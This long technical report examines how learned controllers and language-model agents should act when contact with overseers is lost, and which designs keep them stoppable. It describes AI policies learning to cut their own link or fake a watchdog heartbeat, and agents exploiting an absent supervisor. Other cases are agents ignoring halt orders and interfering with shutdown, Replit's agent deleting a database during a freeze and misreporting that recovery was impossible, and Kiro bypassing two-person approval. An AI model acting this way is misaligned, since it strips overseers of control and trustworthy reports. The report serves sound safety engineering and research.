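Purves and Liò trained policies to balance a pole on a simulated cart, then ran each policy and the cart simulation on separate computers, so both observations and actions could arrive late or get lost. The maximum score was 500. A policy trained without a network scored 495 in simulation but only 92 over poor Wi-Fi, with an average delay of 80 milliseconds and 10 percent of packets lost. Training with a constant delay raised the Wi-Fi score to 218, and training with varying delays and lost packets raised it to 378. In a second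 task, where the policy had to find a key and open a door, the three kinds of training gave success rates of 44, 64 and 74 percent over the same Wi-Fi.

Training on network faults clearly helped, but Purves and Liò's further conclusion, that variation and loss do more harm than constant delay, is less certain. In a follow-up with the pole, training with a constant 50-millisecond delay gave a score of 275, compared with 315 for random delays and 308 for lost packets. The same constant delay had given 218 in the main experiment, so two runs of one method differed by 57 points, more than the 40 points separating the three methods in the follow-up. The policy trained without a network also fell to 288 over a cable with a 2-millisecond delay and no losses, so something besides the network probably contributed to its poor scores.

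*Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding* (Talli, Mason and colleagues, 2025) uses a channel that alternates between good and bad periods, so observations go missing in bursts. The controller learns a simplified model of its environment and acts on that model when no observation arrives. With delays taken from 5G networks, it lost about a third as much reward as standard methods did.

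Two other experiments broke the links between teammates. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (Koirala and Campbell, 2026), four simulated robots crossed each other's paths. Each robot could sense only its nearest neighbour and relied on messages for the rest. With messages off 75 percent of the time, the robots still reached their goals without colliding in a typical run, but at 95 percent only one did. A robot that receives no message starts from the plan it made one step earlier and can adjust it to its latest observation.

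Koirala and Campbell attribute the result to this planning method, since they trained the policy without dropouts. But during training the network also produced actions with the message left blank, so missing messages were not new to it. The gaps were also probably short. If the silent steps were scattered at random, the average gap was four steps at 75 percent dropout and 20 steps at 95 percent.

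*UC-PSRO* (Jiang, 2026) simulates 25 drones that must reach a defended target together while the links between them drop out. One policy, trained with steadily increasing dropout, did better when communication was worse. It succeeded in 35 percent of missions with dropout off and in 62 percent when each link had a 75 percent chance of dropping out. A repeat with new random seeds gave 71 and 89 percent. The drones lost information from their teammates but still had access to their own goal, which did not change.

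Jiang has no definitive explanation, but suggests that training with dropout produced drones that head decisively for the target and depend less on coordination. Full communication may also have become unfamiliar to the policy, because training raised dropout to 60 percent over the first 200 of 600 rounds and then kept it there. However, the policy did best at 75 percent, a level it had never trained on, and a policy trained without dropout also improved slightly, from 27 to 35 percent. Results also varied widely between seeds. A simple rule that steered each drone towards the target and away from threats succeeded in every mission at every level of dropout.

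None of these experiments had a command that stayed in force for hours while the right command changed. The water company could create that case in a simulator of its station by freezing the target at random moments during training, for up to several days, so that the policy trained on every combination of old target and hour. Dey and colleagues' results suggest that this would work for outages up to the longest one in training. But the simulator would have to be accurate about conditions that the station's records don't contain.

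### What an engineer can calculate in advance

A short calculation shows how much an engineer can know about a feedback loop before an outage. Take the same 100-square-metre tank as before, with a very simple controller. The pump delivers 60 cubic metres an hour when the level y is on target, and 200 more for every metre that the level is below it:

q = 60 + 200 · (4 − y)

Suppose the town always draws between 30 and 90 cubic metres an hour. At a level of 4.15 metres the pump delivers 30, which is no more than the town is drawing, so the water can't rise. At 3.85 metres it delivers 90, which is at least what the town is drawing, so the water can't fall. A level that starts between these two levels stays there, however demand varies within that range and however long the radio is down. This holds as long as the gauge and pump work, and the engineer has worked it out without running the station.

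This kind of proof is rarely possible for neural networks. Purves and Liò note that control theorists have worked out how much delay or loss some linear controllers can tolerate, but that deep neural-network policies have no similar guarantees. Alves Neto finds that most learning methods for delayed systems rely on measured performance rather than a proof of stability. Verification software can find the regions of input that lead to wrong outputs, but it often works only for small networks with particular components. A pump policy with four inputs might be small enough, while a policy that works from camera images usually isn't.

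*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) shows how much work testing can take. It studies TaxiNet, which steers a simulated Cessna along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the plane's heading and its distance from the centreline. A one-line formula turns these estimates into a steering command, so only the perception is learned.

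Chakraborty and colleagues wanted to find every starting position and heading from which the plane would leave the runway within ten seconds. They estimated that simulating a million starts would take about 70 days. Their method took about 15 hours, most of it spent rendering images and running TaxiNet on them. It is faster because a second neural network learns to predict which starts are unsafe, but this also makes the answer approximate.

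The search found failures that would have been hard to guess. On one runway in the morning, TaxiNet mistook a marking at the side for the centreline and steered the plane off the runway. From the same position at night, it stayed on the runway because the marking was too dark to see. From other positions it failed only at night, when the centreline was hard to see. Tests run only in daylight would have missed those night failures, and an outage can easily last from day into night.

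### Handing over to simpler logic

An engineer can limit what a policy does without being able to predict it. In the tank above, a pump with a maximum output of 100 cubic metres an hour can raise the water by at most 1 metre an hour, or about 1.7 centimetres a minute. Suppose a separate program reads the level once a minute and switches the pump off at 4.9 metres. Even if the pump takes another minute to stop, the water gets no higher than about 4.94 metres, which is below the 5-metre rim. This holds for any policy, including one that runs the pump at full speed all night.

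This guarantee is much weaker than the one for the feedback formula. It rules out an overflow but allows any level below 4.94 metres, and it doesn't stop the policy from wearing out the pump by constantly changing its speed. The engineer has to identify each hazard and add a limit for it.

At the pumping station, a better plan is to switch from the policy to the feedback formula as soon as the watchdog timer runs out, and to keep the target at 4. The station still follows its last command, but under a controller whose behaviour the engineer has calculated. If the policy saves 10 percent on electricity and the link is down for 20 hours a year, using the formula during outages adds only about 0.02 percent to the annual bill.

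Handover is harder when the trigger is a failing neural network rather than a lost link. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a failure detector, another neural network that predicts from each camera image whether TaxiNet is about to steer the plane off the runway. Each time the detector flags an image, the plane slows by 0.01 metres per second. TaxiNet returns to normal control once an image is classified as safe, but if the warnings continue, the plane may eventually stop. With this system, the share of starting states that lead off the runway fell from 25.75 to 14.83 percent.

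That removes less than half of the unsafe states, possibly because the detector misses some failures and the fallback slows the plane gently. The detector misses failures especially in borderline cases and on a runway with yellow lines, which its training images didn't include. The system can process 25 images a second, so even with a warning on every image, a plane taxiing at 5 metres per second needs 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. The improvement may also be slightly overstated, because some planes that slowed down may have reached the edge after the ten seconds that the analysis covers.

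False alarms are another drawback. Chakraborty and colleagues set the detector to miss as few failures as possible. On a San Francisco runway that it had not trained on, it caught 99.9 percent of failures but misjudged nearly three in ten images overall. Almost all of these errors were safe images that it flagged as failures. A watchdog on a supervisory link doesn't have to interpret images, so an engineer can set its false-alarm rate much more precisely.

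The simple controller must also be able to handle the situation in which it takes over. A plane can't brake to a stop on the runway if it is already a metre from the edge and heading outwards at speed. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) therefore has the normal controller choose only actions that keep the fallback feasible. In its test, a simulated plane had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The method guaranteed a failure probability of at most 10 percent, and the plane never crossed the limit in 900 test runs.

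After 900 runs with no failures, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 300. Both this figure and the paper's guarantee hold only if real operation resembles the test runs. A storm that cuts the link may also produce weather that the tests didn't include.

Some learned controllers do jobs that no simple program can take over. For example, no simple program can finish the task of a robot arm carrying a pan of hot oil, and freezing in place may be the best fallback. In such cases the designer has to choose between letting the policy continue on its old command and stopping it.

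### What training can teach a policy about silence

An engineer who trains a policy on old commands would naturally add the command's age as an input. Dey and colleagues did this with the age of the large model's output, and Jiang's drones receive the current dropout probability. These inputs can help a policy adjust, but they also let it detect when nobody can correct it.

The feedback formula has no reward and does not change with experience, so it can't learn from an outage as a policy that trains on rewards can. Suppose a policy runs a pump and earns reward for the water it delivers. Left alone, it earns 1 per step. When the overseers are in contact, they sometimes slow the pump to protect old pipes, which lowers the average to 0.8 per step because the reward doesn't count pipe protection. With 100 steps left and a working link, the policy's expected reward is 80. If it loses the link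 for the rest of the run, its reward depends on the fallback rule.

| Response to the lost link | Reward | Change from 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 100 | +20 |
| Revert to a default that earns 0.5 per step | 50 | −30 |
| Stop | 0 | −80 |
| Hold for 80 steps, then stop | 80 | 0 |

Under the hold rule, the policy gains 20 in reward by losing contact. Suppose it can raise the chance of losing the link by 10 percentage points, for example by running a motor that interferes with the radio. The expected gain is 2, so training would favour this action if it reduced reward by less than 2 in other ways. Under the stop rule, training would favour giving up as much as 8 in reward to avoid the same increase in risk.

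An incentive to stay in contact can also distort behaviour. A drone that loses reward whenever it stops may avoid a valley with poor reception even when its overseers need it to search there. A policy that can write to the station's network could learn to fake the heartbeat that keeps its watchdog timer from running out.

A well-chosen timer, like the one in the last row of the table, removes the incentive at only one moment. With 50 steps left, a policy that may hold for 80 steps never reaches the stop, so it gains 10 by losing the link. With 200 steps left, it loses 80 by losing the link. Designers would have to adjust the timer continually and know exactly how much correction reduces the reward.

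These incentives affect behaviour only if the policy can influence the link and its training includes outages and counts the reward earned during them. A pump policy that has no effect on the radio, for example, can't learn to cut it off. None of the experiments on delay and dropout described above tested whether a policy would learn to break its own link, so the size of this risk in real equipment is unknown.

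The theory began with a closely related problem. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how to stop a learning system repeatedly without teaching it to avoid being stopped. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or get a larger reward for fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. The robot then gets less reward for going outside than its designers intended, so it may learn to stay indoors.

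They called a system safely interruptible if it ends up with the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. Whether it does so can depend on a small detail of the learning rule. Two standard methods keep a running estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move this estimate towards one of these targets, where r is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and s′ is the next situation:

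Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over all actions a′

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), for the action a′ that the system actually takes next

If a person forces the robot to shut down in s′, Sarsa includes the shutdown in its estimate, which lowers the estimated value of going outside. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in s′, even if the person prevented the robot from taking it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, given enough exploration, and that ordinary Sarsa isn't, although a small change to Sarsa makes it safely interruptible.

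The same idea applies to a lost link if the designer treats both the overseers' corrections and the automatic stop as interruptions. In the pump example, the remaining 100 steps would be worth 100 to a safely interruptible policy whether or not the link was working. Losing the link would therefore not raise that value under the hold rule or lower it under the stop rule.

This indifference has a drawback, because a policy that learns as if stops never happen doesn't prepare for them. A self-driving car with a weak signal should avoid entering a level crossing if losing the link would make it stop on the tracks. The designer would have to add that caution separately.

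Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, later analysed how more learning methods respond when a supervisor changes the action that a policy has chosen. They found that some common algorithms ignore the changes, while others learn, to varying degrees, to avoid changes that reduce their reward. A designer can therefore use the choice of training algorithm to influence how a policy responds to intervention.

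A policy may also take advantage of an outage that it did nothing to cause. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a small test of this called "absent supervisor". A simulated agent has to cross a grid to a goal, and the shortest route passes over a forbidden square. The agent loses reward for using that square only if a supervisor is present, and the display shows whether one is. The two learning algorithms tested learned to go around the square when the supervisor was present and to take the shortcut when it was absent.

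The reward encouraged this behaviour, so the result is unsurprising. It matters for a lost link because the hold rule creates the same arrangement whenever overseers are the only source of correction. Designers could remove the command age from the policy's inputs, but the policy might then perform worse on old commands, and it might still infer an outage from a target that hasn't changed for days. Dey and colleagues varied the ages in training but always gave the network the age as an input, so their results don't show how much its performance depends on that input.

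A more reliable remedy is to apply the penalty without the overseer. If the designers can measure strain on the old pipes, they can penalize it in the reward at every step, so the policy no longer gains from losing contact. They can't do this for problems they haven't thought of, and catching those is one of the main reasons to have an overseer.

### The four conditions for holding, applied to a learned controller

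An engineer can leave a fixed loop on an old command if the loop still corrects disturbances, local protection still works, the right setpoint changes slowly and the last command was safe. The first condition is much harder to check for a learned controller, because it may correct disturbances only in situations like those in its training. The engineer needs results from tests that keep the controller on an old command in changed conditions for as long as the longest outage the station is supposed to ride through.

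Local protection is the safeguard least affected by replacing fixed logic with a learned controller. A float switch that cuts power to the pump works the same way whatever controls the pump. But a policy can learn to use the switch as a routine control. If the training simulator includes the switch and doesn't penalise trips, filling the tank until the switch trips may earn as much reward as regulating the level. A single stuck switch would then cause an overflow. Designers can prevent this by penalising every trip in training, and operators can watch for it by counting trips in service.

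A neural network that runs the pump can leave less margin for an outdated target, even though the right water level for the town changes no faster than before. If the policy saves electricity by letting the tank run low before dawn, less water remains to cover an unexpected morning peak, and an old target becomes risky sooner. The engineer therefore has to calculate the safe length of an outage from the levels the policy actually keeps, which may differ from those the old formula kept.

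Checking that the last command was safe also gives less protection when the controller is a learned policy. With the formula, limiting the target to 4.6 metres effectively limits the water level too, as long as the loop is working. A policy given a target of 4 metres could still let the water reach an unsafe level unless a separate program limits the pump.

Even a policy that passes all four checks might behave differently when it loses contact, a possibility engineers never had to consider with a feedback formula. They can test for this by deliberately cutting the link during trials, recording the pump's operation on site, and comparing the recordings with periods of normal contact when the level, target and demand were similar. If the policy runs the pump differently when the link is down, the station should switch to the formula as soon as it loses contact.

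## Language-model agents that lose contact with the people overseeing them

The pumping station can fall back on a simple formula, but most work that companies give language-model agents, such as answering customers, editing code or reorganising records, has no such fallback. When the person overseeing the work stops responding, the agent can carry on, pause, or undo part of what it has done.

A language-model agent usually consists of a model on a distant server and an ordinary program, often called a harness, that passes the model's requests to software tools and returns the results. If the connection between the two fails, the agent stops immediately, because the harness has no new requests to pass on. Deciding what the agent should do is harder when every connection works but its overseer doesn't reply. An administrator who hasn't answered a request for approval may be asleep, travelling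 or still reading it.

### A task in words

An order such as "Move our customer records to the new database and tidy them up" leaves the agent to work out what counts as tidy. Two entries with the same name and address may be duplicates, or they may belong to a father and son. The agent can ask the administrator until it loses contact. After that, it has to act on its own interpretation of the order, and nobody will notice if it is wrong.

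The 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, addressed this problem. Models were to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. If a user's goals were unclear during a task with real effects, they were to minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. An agent following this advice would list the likely duplicates for the administrator instead of merging them.

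Unlike a PLC's setpoint, an order to a language model can also get lost. The model works from the text of a conversation, which may grow too long for it to process. OpenAI explained that ChatGPT then keeps the newest and most relevant parts of the history and drops the rest, and that the user may not know. An instruction from the first hour, such as "leave the archived accounts alone", could be lost while the agent is still working. On a long job, the harness should keep the orders in a separate record and show them to the model again at every step.

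Some tasks, such as holding a tank at 4 metres or keeping records tidy, have no natural end. The feedback loop controlling the tank only ever adjusts one pump, but an agent told to keep the records tidy finds new things to do whenever new records arrive, and each one is a decision that nobody has reviewed.

Many of an agent's steps are also hard to reverse. If a pump overfills a tank slightly, the control loop slows the pump and the town uses the extra water. But an agent can't recall an email, or restore a deleted file unless someone kept a copy. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's live production database in July 2025. The founder found out only afterwards. An order to freeze all changes was in force at the time, so the database would have survived if the agent had kept following its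 last command.

### Stopping with half the records moved

Suppose a company asks an agent to move a million customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent works in batches of 10,000. For each batch, it copies the records to the new database in a slightly different format, deletes them from the old one, and then updates the list that the company's website uses to find each customer's record. A batch takes 6 minutes, so the whole job takes 10 hours.

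After five hours, the administrator who approved the job becomes unreachable. The agent has finished 50 batches. It has copied all of batch 51 and deleted 4,000 of its records from the old database, but it hasn't updated the list.

| Response | Customers who can't log in | Original records still in the old database |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the whole job | 0 | 0 |
| Stop at once | 4,000 | 496,000 |
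| Complete the batch, then pause | 0 | 490,000 |
| Undo the batch, then pause | 0 | 500,000 |

Stopping immediately locks out 4,000 customers, because the website looks up their records in the old database and those records exist only in the new one. No records are lost, but someone has to work out how far the agent had got before fixing the problem. Finishing the batch takes a few more minutes and leaves every customer with a working account.

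Finishing the job also leaves every account working, as long as the agent has made no mistake. But if its conversion shortens phone numbers to ten digits, finishing will damage every overseas customer's number and delete the last originals. Pausing preserves about half of the originals and gives the administrator a chance to spot the fault. The company needs a backup for the records that have already moved.

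Finishing the batch is usually better than undoing it, because the agent has already completed 50 batches and may never have reversed one. Undoing makes sense when the current batch looks wrong. The agent must then restore the deleted records from a backup, because the copies in the new database have damaged phone numbers.

Smaller batches let the agent reach a safe stopping point sooner after it loses contact, but they make the job take longer. In this example, the agent moves 2,000 records a minute and spends one extra minute per batch on checks and on updating the list. With batches of 10,000, the job takes 10 hours, and if contact fails at a random moment, the agent is on average 3 minutes from the end of a batch. Batches of 100,000 would shorten the job to 8.5 hours but raise that average to over 25 minutes. With batches of 1,000, the average would be 45 seconds and the job would take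 25 hours.

The agent could avoid most of the dilemma by copying every record first and leaving the old database untouched, with the website still using it. An interruption during the copying would then harm nobody. The administrator would have to approve only the switch to the new database and the deletion of the old one. This plan requires extra storage, and the agent must carry over any changes that customers make during the copying.

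Databases have a built-in version of the same idea called a transaction, which is a group of changes that the database applies completely or not at all. If the list of customer locations is in the old database, the agent can delete a batch and update the list in one transaction. If the connection breaks halfway through, the database cancels both changes, and the website can still find every customer.

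Such precautions matter even for an agent whose designers never want it to stop, because its model may become unavailable. Perez (2026) reports in *The Law of Stop* that the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Any job running on either model at the time would have had to stop or switch to another model, whatever stage it had reached.

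### Carrying on compared with waiting

Pausing can do harm. If the contract for the old server in the example ends at midnight, 490,000 customers whom the agent could have moved in under five hours will lose their accounts. When an agent answers customers or keeps a website running, stopping causes an outage. People are also silent for ordinary reasons every night and weekend, so an agent that stops whenever nobody answers will often waste hours waiting on questions that turn out not to matter.

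Users may respond to these delays by approving everything in advance. Wang and colleagues note that practitioners often have to choose between letting an agent run to the end and reviewing every step. OpenAI warned in 2025 that repeatedly confirming trivial actions could teach users to confirm everything. A rule that makes agents wait too often can therefore leave them less supervised in practice than a looser rule would.

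The case for waiting rests on what happens to mistakes when nobody is checking. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, examined whether an agent's errors come in clusters. They used a type of model in which every error temporarily raises the rate of further errors. With only one kind of error, the rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − s)

Here μ is the rate of errors that arise on their own, s stands for the time of each earlier error, and φ describes how strongly an error raises the risk and how quickly that effect fades. If each error leads directly to n others on average, and n is below 1, one original error produces a total of

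1 + n + n² + … = 1 / (1 − n)

Suppose, using invented values, that n is 0.2 when a person checks the work and 0.5 when nobody does. Each original error then grows to 1.25 errors with checking and 2 without it, so losing the checker raises the number of errors by 60 percent.

Yan and colleagues compared models with and without this memory of past errors, using records from 163 sessions of coding agents and 950 runs of a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with conflicting goals. In both sets of records, including earlier errors improved the prediction of later ones, which is moderate evidence that errors cluster. However, the analysis was exploratory, the labels for the coding errors were provisional, and the sessions used to test the prediction contained only 52 errors. A difficult part of a task can also cause several errors in a row without one leading to the next.

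Yan and colleagues assume that supervision breaks up the clusters, but the records don't show this. They also mention an experiment in which false earlier steps made language models less accurate on later steps, except for the tested versions that reason before answering. Agents built on reasoning models may therefore suffer less from this problem.

In many jobs, an agent waiting to hear from its administrator can keep doing useful work that is reversible. It can continue copying records and checking the copies, and leave the deletions for later. If the administrator returns and finds a mistake in the conversion, the company has lost only some computing time. The agent then has to choose between stopping and continuing only for the steps it can't reverse. This works less well when waiting also has irreversible effects, as with the server that shuts down at midnight, so an administrator who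 knows about such a deadline should decide beforehand what the agent may do when the deadline arrives.

The agent must also be unable to skip the approval. Wang and colleagues describe a bug fix that Amazon gave to its Kiro agent. The agent was working with the elevated permissions of an engineer, so it could get around the rule that two people must approve any production change. A cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours as a result. In the database example, the agent's own account should lack permission to delete the old database. The administrator can grant it temporarily when the copy is ready.

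### What developers have published

The 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* had a rule that resembles the expiry time engineers set for a command. OpenAI required an agent and its user to agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covered the sub-goals the agent could pursue, the side effects that were acceptable, and when the agent had to pause for clarification or approval. OpenAI suggested recording the scope in a fixed format, with fields for the allowed tools, the maximum cost and the latest time. Every scope had to include a shutdown timer, and when the timer ran out, the agent had to stop acting until the user confirmed a new scope.

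In one of OpenAI's examples, a model arranging a business trip to London proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for completing all reservations, and asks the user to confirm before it books anything. If the user confirms, then boards a plane and can't reply, the model may keep booking within those limits. It may not spend $4,300, even if the only suitable hotel would bring the total that high, because the scope changes only with explicit approval.

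In engineering terms, the agent holds its last command until the timer expires and then stops. It also waits wherever its scope requires approval. A user who sets a 24-hour timer for a task that could go badly wrong within an hour has the same problem as a utility that sends an order with an effectively infinite duration.

OpenAI also said that an agent planning an irreversible action should reduce the problems that might follow if the system crashed or someone ordered it to stop. The suggested precautions include backing up the current state, trying the action in a dry run, and recording what the agent has done and how to reverse it. If the agent delegates work, its sub-agents have to operate under the same scope and obey the same orders to stop, because otherwise they could, for example, keep deleting records after the main agent had paused.

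Under these rules, an agent gains no extra authority when nobody answers it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. An agent halfway through the database job shouldn't decide by itself that the customers would be better off with a different system.

OpenAI replaced the 2025 edition on 29 October 2026, so the timer rule describes what the company asked for until then. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, puts more weight on judgement and says that models should handle situations their instructions don't explicitly address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), describes a new principle of cooperating with people who monitor, correct or stop the system. This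 cooperation starts when a person gives an order, so the principle doesn't by itself settle what an agent should do when nobody gives one.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main criticism was that many of the new examples teach little about difficult cases because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once. An unanswered request for approval at 11 pm, with a server shutting down at midnight, is one such difficult case.

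An agent also learns rules of this sort through training, whereas an engineer programs them directly into a PLC. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and explains that the text plays a crucial role in training. Training makes a behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so a company that wants its agent to stop after 24 hours should put the timer in the harness, where it will expire regardless of what the model has learned.

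### Whether agents stop when told to

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how agents respond to an order to stop in the middle of a harmless task. The task was to log in to a server, look up its disk usage, memory, load and busiest processes, and write a summary, without changing anything. After the agent's first or second command, the test software delivered a halt notice telling any automated agent to issue no further commands, report what it had done and why it had stopped, and return control to its operator.

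The notice appeared at the end of the output from the agent's latest command in half of the trials, and as a message in the conversation in the rest. All 20 runs in a control group that did the same task without a halt finished, so any agent that stopped early in the other groups was probably responding to the notice.

| Setting | Model | Runs that stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Real server, halt in tool output | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 |
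| Real server, halt as a message | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 |
| Real server, repeat with halt in tool output | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 |
| Real server, repeat with halt in tool output | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 of 20 |
| Simulated tools, halt in tool output | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 of 20 |
| Simulated tools, halt in tool output | Five other models | 8 of 100 |

The two OpenAI models ran about 2.5 more commands on average after the halt notice, which was roughly the rest of the job. Their final reports never mentioned the notice when it appeared in the tool output, but always did when it came as a message. Even then, the models finished the task before mentioning it, so making the order more visible wasn't enough to make them obey it.

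Ignoring the notice in the tool output is easier to defend than ignoring the message, which left less room for doubt. Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, text from tools has no authority by default, because anyone who can write to a web page or a file could plant instructions there. But a model may still follow instructions in tool output if they are clearly intended and low-risk, and a request to stop reading disk statistics arguably qualifies.

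Munirathinam also tested a notice at login that denied automated agents access. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials but never stopped mid-task. Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew in 11 of 20 and stopped mid-task in 16 of 20. Munirathinam concludes that such signals have less effect once an agent is working. That fits the results for the OpenAI models but not for Gemini, where chance could explain the difference between the two results. A company can't assume that an agent that withdraws at login will also stop mid-task.

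The binary score counts an agent as failing to stop even if it was nearly done and ran only two more harmless commands before reporting the halt. An agent that keeps deleting records gets the same score, though its failure is much more serious. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are also well behind the models companies deploy at the end of 2026, so the rates are poor predictions for current agents. The large gap between models tested on the same task is likely to be the more lasting result.

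All of these agents received an order, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent would do if its overseer went silent and it had no order to notice or obey. Most of the related studies that Munirathinam discusses also give the agent a message to read. In one, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish warned models that their environment would shut down before they could finish. Some models interfered with the shutdown, in up to 97 percent of runs, even under explicit instructions to allow it. In another, users changed their minds during a web task and sent new instructions.

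Researchers could reuse the database job to test how an agent responds to silence. An approver would answer the agent's first few requests and then stop replying, while in a control group the approver would answer every request. The researchers would record whether the agent waited, went ahead without approval or looked for a way around the approval step, and whether it left the records in a usable state. They would need to vary how long the silence lasts, because an agent that waits for five minutes may behave differently after five hours.

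### Enforcing the stop from outside

Munirathinam also built a stop that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. The harness reads every tool result and, if it finds the halt notice, ends the run before the model can make another request. It stopped all 120 runs across six models and never triggered in 60 runs without a halt. On the same simulated task, the models stopped by themselves in only 28 of 120 runs. A perfect score is expected from a program that follows a fixed rule, but it shows that the rule worked with each model's way of requesting tools.

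The harness could also respond to silence by running a watchdog timer on the administrator's replies and refusing the agent's requests once the timer expired. Refusing them partway through a batch would produce the worst outcome in the database table, with 4,000 customers locked out. The harness should instead let the agent finish its current batch, refuse to start another, and enforce a hard limit if the agent never finishes. This is fixed logic around a learned controller, like the separate program that switches off the pump before the tank overflows.

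In November 2026, OpenAI described a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. At the speed in the database example, an agent could move about 1,170 more records in that time. Stopping the model's output doesn't cancel a command that a tool has already begun, such as a deletion running inside the database. And if the central system loses its connection to the job, the job will stop only if it has its own timer or a permission that expires.

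The harness should also keep the log. Yan and colleagues mention that after the Replit agent deleted the founder's database, it incorrectly reported that recovery was impossible. An administrator who returns after a night without contact and relies on the agent's summary could abandon data that a backup would restore.

### The EU's "safe state"

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". On a plain reading, an immediate stop that locks out 4,000 customers, as in the database example, would not meet this requirement. The wording resembles the minimal risk condition for automated vehicles and leaves similar room for disagreement.

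Perez, a law professor, argues that the requirement is rarely detailed enough to settle hard questions such as who may stop a system, when, and what counts as a safe state. He surveyed forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve, or when the system may resume. The administrator in the database job has to deal with all three, by halting any sub-agents too, keeping the originals and the log, and checking the finished batches before letting the agent continue.

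Perez also had two language models from different laboratories classify reports of harm from AI. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means for it, while for informational, economic and societal harms, legal authority or institutions were usually lacking. The 80 percent figure probably overstates how often stopping fails, because a system that someone halts in time may never make the news.

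A stop button also works only if someone presses it. Perez describes a man who, in February 2026, fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without using the marked stop button, though they had the authority to use it, and he died ten days later. An agent working overnight may have nobody present to stop it, so a stop button protects users only if a timer or other automatic trigger can also activate it.

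*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed this requirement and the other duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It also notes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The high-risk category covers certain regulated products and their safety components, along with uses in eight listed areas such as education and the administration of justice. An agent that moves a shop's customer records would probably fall outside it, leaving the shop to decide what a safe state is.

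## Attackers who cut the link or send the last command

An attacker can cut a radio link at the worst moment, whereas a storm cuts it at random. The attacker may also have sent the last command that got through.

The engineer who sets the pumping station's response to a lost link faces a dilemma. If the pumps stop when the radio fails, anyone who can jam the radio can cut off the town's water. If the station holds its last target, jamming achieves little by itself. But an attacker who gets one false command through and then cuts the link can leave the station following that command, while the operators can neither see nor correct the problem.

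| Response to a lost link | Attacker can only cut the link | Attacker can also send one command first |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The pumps stop whenever the attacker wants | The pumps stop |
| Hold | The station keeps to the operators' target | The station keeps to the attacker's target until someone arrives |
| Hold for a time, then revert | The station ends up at its stored default | The attacker's target lasts until the timer runs out |

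The length of the timer affects both kinds of attack. If the station stops after three seconds without a heartbeat, an attacker can shut it down with a few seconds of jamming. If it keeps following its last command for 3.5 hours before stopping, the attacker has to jam the link for that long, which gives the company time to look for the transmitter. But a malicious last command would also stay in force for those 3.5 hours.

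Suppose the attacker sets the target to 0.5 metres while the town is drawing 60 cubic metres an hour. The pumps switch off, and the water level falls 0.6 metres an hour, from 4 metres to 1.9 by the time the timer runs out. If the station then stops, the pumps stay off and the tank is empty about three hours later. If it reverts to a stored target of 3.5 metres, the pumps start again and refill the tank.

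The earlier model for t*, the best time to stop, assumed that outages end at random. A determined jammer can keep jamming until the timer runs out, so the chance that the link will return in time is no longer a reason to hold. With μ set to 0, t* in the original example falls from 3.5 hours to 2 hours. But the model doesn't count the benefit of forcing the attacker to jam for longer.

### When attackers cut the link

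CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), from one of Poland's national cybersecurity teams, describes coordinated attacks on 29 December 2025, during a period of snowstorms and low temperatures. The attackers targeted more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant with almost half a million customers. At the farms, they damaged the remote terminal units (RTUs) in the substations that connect each farm to the grid. The regional grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them, but the farms kept generating electricity.

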